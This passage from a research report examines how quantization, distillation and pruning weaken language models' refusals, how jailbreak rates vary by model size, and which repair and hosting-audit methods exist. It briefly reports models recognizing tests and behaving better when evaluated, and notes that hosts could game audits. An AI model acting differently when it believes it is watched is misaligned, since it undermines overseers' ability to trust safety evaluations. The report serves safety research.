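By this measure the mid-priced model is the most dangerous, because it is much easier to jailbreak than Astra and much more capable than Luna. The calculation assumes that jailbreaking doesn't make a model less capable, and it leaves out the safeguards around each model, so it can't be used to rank the actual products. But it shows why a developer can't assume that risk falls steadily with price.

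Limited capability makes a cheap model less able to help with harm, but this protection shrinks as cheap models improve. On four automated tests related to known chemical and biological weapons, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5. Limited capability also never protected against harms that take little skill, such as writing abusive messages.

A small model's safety score may overstate how reliably it refuses harmful requests. In its tests of jailbreaks spread over several messages, OpenAI judges whether a reply could meaningfully help someone do harm. If a jailbreak works on a small model but the answer is too vague or mistaken to help, the reply could still pass as safe.

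### What the comparisons leave open

These results can't show what compression does to a commercial model, because the developers don't say how they made their small models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the same types of data and training as Astra. Anthropic says that Haiku 5.5 went through pretraining and then substantial further training, on data that included text from other models. In these descriptions, neither company gives a model's size or says whether it distilled, pruned or quantized the model. Luna could be easier to jailbreak because it is small, because of how OpenAI shrank it, or because it had less training against attacks.

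Each small model has also had its own safety training, so its scores are weak evidence about copies that other people compress. The good scores on plain requests suggest that developers can preserve or restore refusals when they make a model cheaper.

The developers also choose the tests, and outside testers have often focused on the flagship models. SecureBio, for example, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no such figure for Luna. Gray Swan's benchmark is more useful here because it tests large and small models with the same attacks.

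Models that recognize a test may behave better than they would in normal use, which could inflate the safety scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 8.8% of runs, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol.

A good score may apply to only one version of a model. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, while its coding tool, Codex, kept using the earlier ones. For a time, two versions of each model were in use under the same name, and the July results covered only one of them.

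## Repairing compressed models and testing what is shipped

The argument from price pressure depends on developers neither repairing nor rechecking the safety that compression damages. Researchers have developed several repairs, most of which take only minutes or hours to run on a small model. But these repairs protect users only if the people who compress models apply them, and nobody has counted how many do.

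### Patching a model after quantization

Q-resafe, the repair that Chen and colleagues designed, uses the original model as a teacher for its own quantized copy.

1. The original and the copy answer the same prompts. In each pair, the original's answer counts as the better one, so nobody has to label the data.
2. The method scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the weight matters to the answers. By default, the top 60% count as safety-critical.
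3. Direct preference optimization then makes the better answers more likely, adjusting only the safety-critical weights.
4. The method rounds the adjustment to the copy's own low-bit format before adding it.

The table shows what happened to a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat when Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights they adjusted.

| Weights adjusted | Successful attacks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
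| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The unpatched figure matches the one for a build whose quantization included further training on harmless chat, so much of what the patch repaired was probably damage from that training. The patch also worked on NF4, a format that only rounds the weights, but less completely: the attack success rate fell from 23.9% to 5.5%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. Chen and colleagues checked that the patched models were still useful on ordinary questions, but this check would not show whether they had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

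### Adding safety to the quantizer's objective

Instead of patching a finished copy, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantizer tries to preserve. Their method compares the copy with two full-precision models, the chat model and the pretrained model it came from:

loss = KL(chat model, copy) − 0.75 · KL(pretrained model, copy)

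The loss uses KL divergence, as distillation does. A low loss means that the copy is close to the chat model and far from the pretrained one. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two full-precision models. For example, if later training raised the probability of "Sorry" from 2% to 60%, the loss penalizes a copy in which that probability falls back towards 2%.

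The quantizer rescales and rotates the weights before rounding them, and searches for the rescaling and rotation that give the rounded model the lowest value of this loss. These changes would cancel out exactly at full precision, and the weights themselves aren't trained on the loss. Quantizing a model with 7 billion weights took 26 minutes, compared with 22 for the method this one builds on, and the finished model runs no slower.

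Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than the usual 4-bit formats. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 before quantization, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with their method. The gains on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B were only 0.8 and 0.3 points.

Even the Llama-3.1 gain may be smaller than it looks, because Wee and colleagues tried five strengths for the second term on the same test and reported the best result. The five scores averaged 58.9, compared with 58.0 for an ordinary KL loss without the second term. The 128 calibration passages also came from an encyclopedia, so they contained few requests a model should refuse.

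Companies often train a chat model further on their own data before quantizing it, and this training can weaken the model's refusals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to repair that damage. Before the further training, it fits a simple classifier to each layer of the safe model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. During quantization, it keeps the activations for harmless requests close to what they were and pushes those for harmful requests further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

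In tests by Tan and colleagues, the method cut harmful replies from an average of 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. In most of these tests, however, 5% to 20% of the company's training data was deliberately harmful. With clean data, the method cut harmful replies from 3.1% to 0.8%. It took under 40 minutes on a desktop graphics card for a 7-billion-weight model. The tests used 8-bit quantization, so the results may not extend to 4-bit copies.

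### Protecting weights, and what it costs

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, leave the weights most important to safety and fairness unrounded. They score each weight by how sensitive the model's safety is to it, minus how sensitive its general ability is, and add a similar score for fairness. In the main tests, they kept the top-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits and used AWQ to round the rest to 4 bits.

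The table shows the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B to harmful requests in three languages.

| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

Leaving weights unrounded should at best restore the original model's behaviour, but the protected copy gave safe replies to Korean requests more than four times as often as the original. Rounding the other 40% of the weights may have happened to push the model towards refusal, or something else may have differed between the tests. The protected copies of Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B improved on their originals by much less, at most 9 points in any language.

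Protection also uses up much of the memory that quantization saves. If a share k of the weights stays at 16 bits, the average is:

bits per weight = 16k + 4(1 − k)

Protecting 60% of the weights brings the average to 11.2 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 11.2 gigabytes instead of 4. Protecting 40% brings it to 8.8 bits, more than an ordinary 8-bit copy. The method is hard to recommend at these settings, because 8-bit copies usually stay close to the original. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests of Llama, an 8-bit floating-point format lost at most 1.5 points in any of the three languages, while AWQ lost up to 7.2. Protecting 20% of the weights, for an average of 6.4 bits, makes more sense. At that setting, attacks from a set of English requests succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 6.0% under plain AWQ, though accuracy on SafetyBench fell by about two points.

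Wee and colleagues make the same objection to Q-resafe, arguing that it mixes precisions and so loses the efficiency gained from quantization. This applies only to the version that skips training and keeps safety-critical weights at 16 bits. The main version stores its patch in low-bit form. Its 4-bit Llama-2-7B takes up 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 12.6 for the original and 2.8 for the smallest 4-bit builds that Chen and colleagues tested, so it keeps most of the saving.

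### Teaching a model to refuse again

A distilled or pruned model may need training rather than better rounding. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of safety training that uses only 100 harmful prompts and relies on the refusal direction in a model's activations.

1. Adding the refusal direction to the model's activations produces a temporary teacher that refuses everything, including harmless requests.
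2. Comparing the teacher's token probabilities with the ordinary model's identifies 50 tokens that are typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".
3. The ordinary model answers the harmful prompts in its own words, and training moves its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

The training focuses on so few tokens that it does little harm to other abilities. The average success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the model's average score on general tests rose slightly. The attack success rate for Llama-3-8B hardly changed, going from 3.8% to 3.5%.

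The results depend heavily on which tokens are chosen. When Li and colleagues chose them using text written by the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the method picked mostly line breaks. Training on those raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 1% to 75%.

Li and colleagues tested SafeSteer on full-precision chat models, so we don't know whether it can restore refusals that compression has removed. It has a reasonable chance of working in quantized models, because the refusal direction usually survives rounding. It is unlikely to work in a student that never learned to refuse, because the method needs an existing refusal direction. The general tests also provide little evidence about over-refusal, which is a concern when the teacher refuses everything.

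### Training at the final precision

A developer can avoid a gap between the tested and shipped models by training the model at the precision it will ship in. In quantization-aware training, the model computes its answers with rounded weights, while the training software keeps and updates a more precise copy of each weight. The model therefore learns to work despite the rounding. If safety training happens this way too, developers who test the model's refusals are already testing the low-bit model.

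OpenAI stored most of the weights of its open gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, in MXFP4 during post-training and ran its evaluations in the same format, which takes 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot took the same approach in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, whose main weights use 4 bits each, and later with Kimi K2.5. It reported K2 Thinking's benchmark results at 4 bits, though those benchmarks measured capability rather than refusal.

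Low-precision training makes the test results apply to the model that ships, but it doesn't make that model safe. When Chen and colleagues used quantization-aware training on harmless chat, Llama-2 still became easier to attack, so the training data has to include refusals.

Ferrara points out that two identical model files can run at different precisions, because the serving software determines whether multiplication is done in 16 bits or 4. Anyone can also compress an official 4-bit model further.

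### What hosting companies serve

Many businesses use open models through a hosting company and can't tell from the model's name how the host runs it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that didn't statistically match those of the published weights. The paper also notes that companies reselling access to many hosts acknowledge that quantization differs among those hosts.

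A mismatch doesn't prove quantization, let alone fraud. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes undisclosed quantization from honest software differences and from the substitution of another model, and notes that quantization can change a model's behaviour without malicious intent. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts may also add their own safety filters. The hosted version could then refuse more than the original.

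*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that host gpt-oss-120B. Six of them, sold under labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8" (an 8-bit format), scored on average 5.5 points lower than the reference services on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another. Their outputs alone were enough to tell them apart. Storing the weights in 8 bits is unlikely to explain the lower scores, since most of gpt-oss's weights already have only 4 bits. These six services may do more arithmetic at low precision, or differ in other settings. If so, a model trained at its final precision can still reach users in a form its developer never tested.

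Buyers can sometimes detect quantization by sending test prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many they need:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)

Here ε is the share of requests that the host sends to the quantized copy, q is the chance that a single reply reveals the copy, and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to detect it. In a test on a very small Qwen model, q was 0.42 with a suitable prompt. At that value, a buyer needs about 72 queries for a 95% chance of detecting a host that sends 10% of requests to a 4-bit copy, and eight if the host sends all of them. With an unsuitable prompt, q was only 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate.

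Other methods have different weaknesses. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reliably detected 8-bit and 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 7 billion weights, but it relies on summaries the host must release. For an 8-bit copy of a 1.5-billion-weight model, it caught 4% to 45% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, depending on the subject. The fingerprint in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) still identifies a model after 4-bit quantization, so a buyer could confirm which model is running without learning its precision. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that honest hosts also change settings such as temperature and default system prompts, and an audit could mistake these changes for a cheaper model. A dishonest host could recognize the test prompts and send only those to the full model.

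A buyer who cares about refusal can test for it without solving this problem, by sending harmful requests to the hosted service and counting the refusals, whatever the model's precision. The result holds only until the host changes something, so the buyer would need to repeat the test from time to time.

### What evaluations and laws should name

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the build that someone actually tested, so it should state that build's precision and configuration. This would cost developers almost nothing. The nominal bit width alone isn't enough. Ferrara measured two builds with the same 2-bit label, and they came to 2.8 bits per weight in Qwen and 2.2 in Gemma. (Ferrara's article says that labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14, but his paper shows that they overstate it, by 11% to 40%. Three to 14 is roughly how much smaller the builds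 are than the originals.)

Settings other than precision also affect test results. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the stereotypes in some model families and made no difference in others, so a bias score measured with reasoning on may not apply to the same model with reasoning off.

Current laws come close to requiring this but do not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. The law doesn't mention quantization, so a developer could reasonably decide that a 4-bit copy needs no new report. The law's risk assessments cover catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people,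 and not everyday refusals or stereotypes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by expressly covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including the results of their evaluations. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties rarely apply to someone who compresses another company's model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantizing a small model takes minutes,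 so the maker of a 4-bit copy would use far less than that.

### Which builds to retest

Testing every build thoroughly would be wasteful if most are fine. Kadadekar therefore proposes a screening index that looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It uses four measures: the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. The index is a weighted sum:

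index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change from the original model, scaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. Measures that tracked the loss of refusals more closely get larger weights, w. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk.

The index flagged 22 of the 45 builds, including all ten that were dangerous or nearly dangerous, and left the other 23 in the low-risk group. A developer who used it would fully test about half the builds. The best single measure, the share of unique openings, flagged nine of the ten.

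Kadadekar tuned the index on the same builds he tested it on, which makes its perfect score less impressive. He recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out one build each time, and got the same result. But he had already chosen the four measures and the cutoff using all the data, and the other builds of the same model stayed in the calculation. Leaving out a whole model family would be a harder test. Even without these problems, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar says anyone using different models or software should recalibrate the index first.

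It's also unclear how much work the index saves. To measure how a build words its refusals, someone has to send it harmful requests, and they could count how many it refuses instead. A rule based on the drop in refusals would catch all ten builds by definition, because Kadadekar used that drop to class them as dangerous.

Retesting every build is hardest to justify at moderate compression settings. None of Kadadekar's llama.cpp builds with a nominal width of 5 bits or more failed his checks, and their refusal rates barely changed. A developer with limited time would do better to concentrate on AWQ, GPTQ and very low bit widths than to retest every 8-bit copy. Ordinary 4-bit builds are harder to exempt, given the shifts Kaya found and the Q4_K_M build Kadadekar rejected.

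Computing costs are a weaker objection. If each answer to Kadadekar's 468 safety prompts is 200 tokens long, a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights can generate them all in under half an hour on a cheap data-centre GPU, for about 14 cents. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before each answer would need about 12 hours and $3.50. Even 100 prompts would be enough to identify the worst builds. If a model refuses 90% of them, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a 20-point drop would be obvious, though a 3-point drop would be too small to detect.

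People's time costs more, especially for tests of bias, because someone has to check that the automated judge is right. Judges of open-ended answers often disagree. Ferrara's two independent judges agreed on 85% of one set of 160 answers.

The hardest problem is the number of compressed copies made by third parties. A developer can give users a safer default by testing and publishing its own 4-bit version, but it can't test every copy that others upload. The websites that distribute those copies are better placed to test them, since they could run the same 100 prompts on each new upload and show the result next to the file size.
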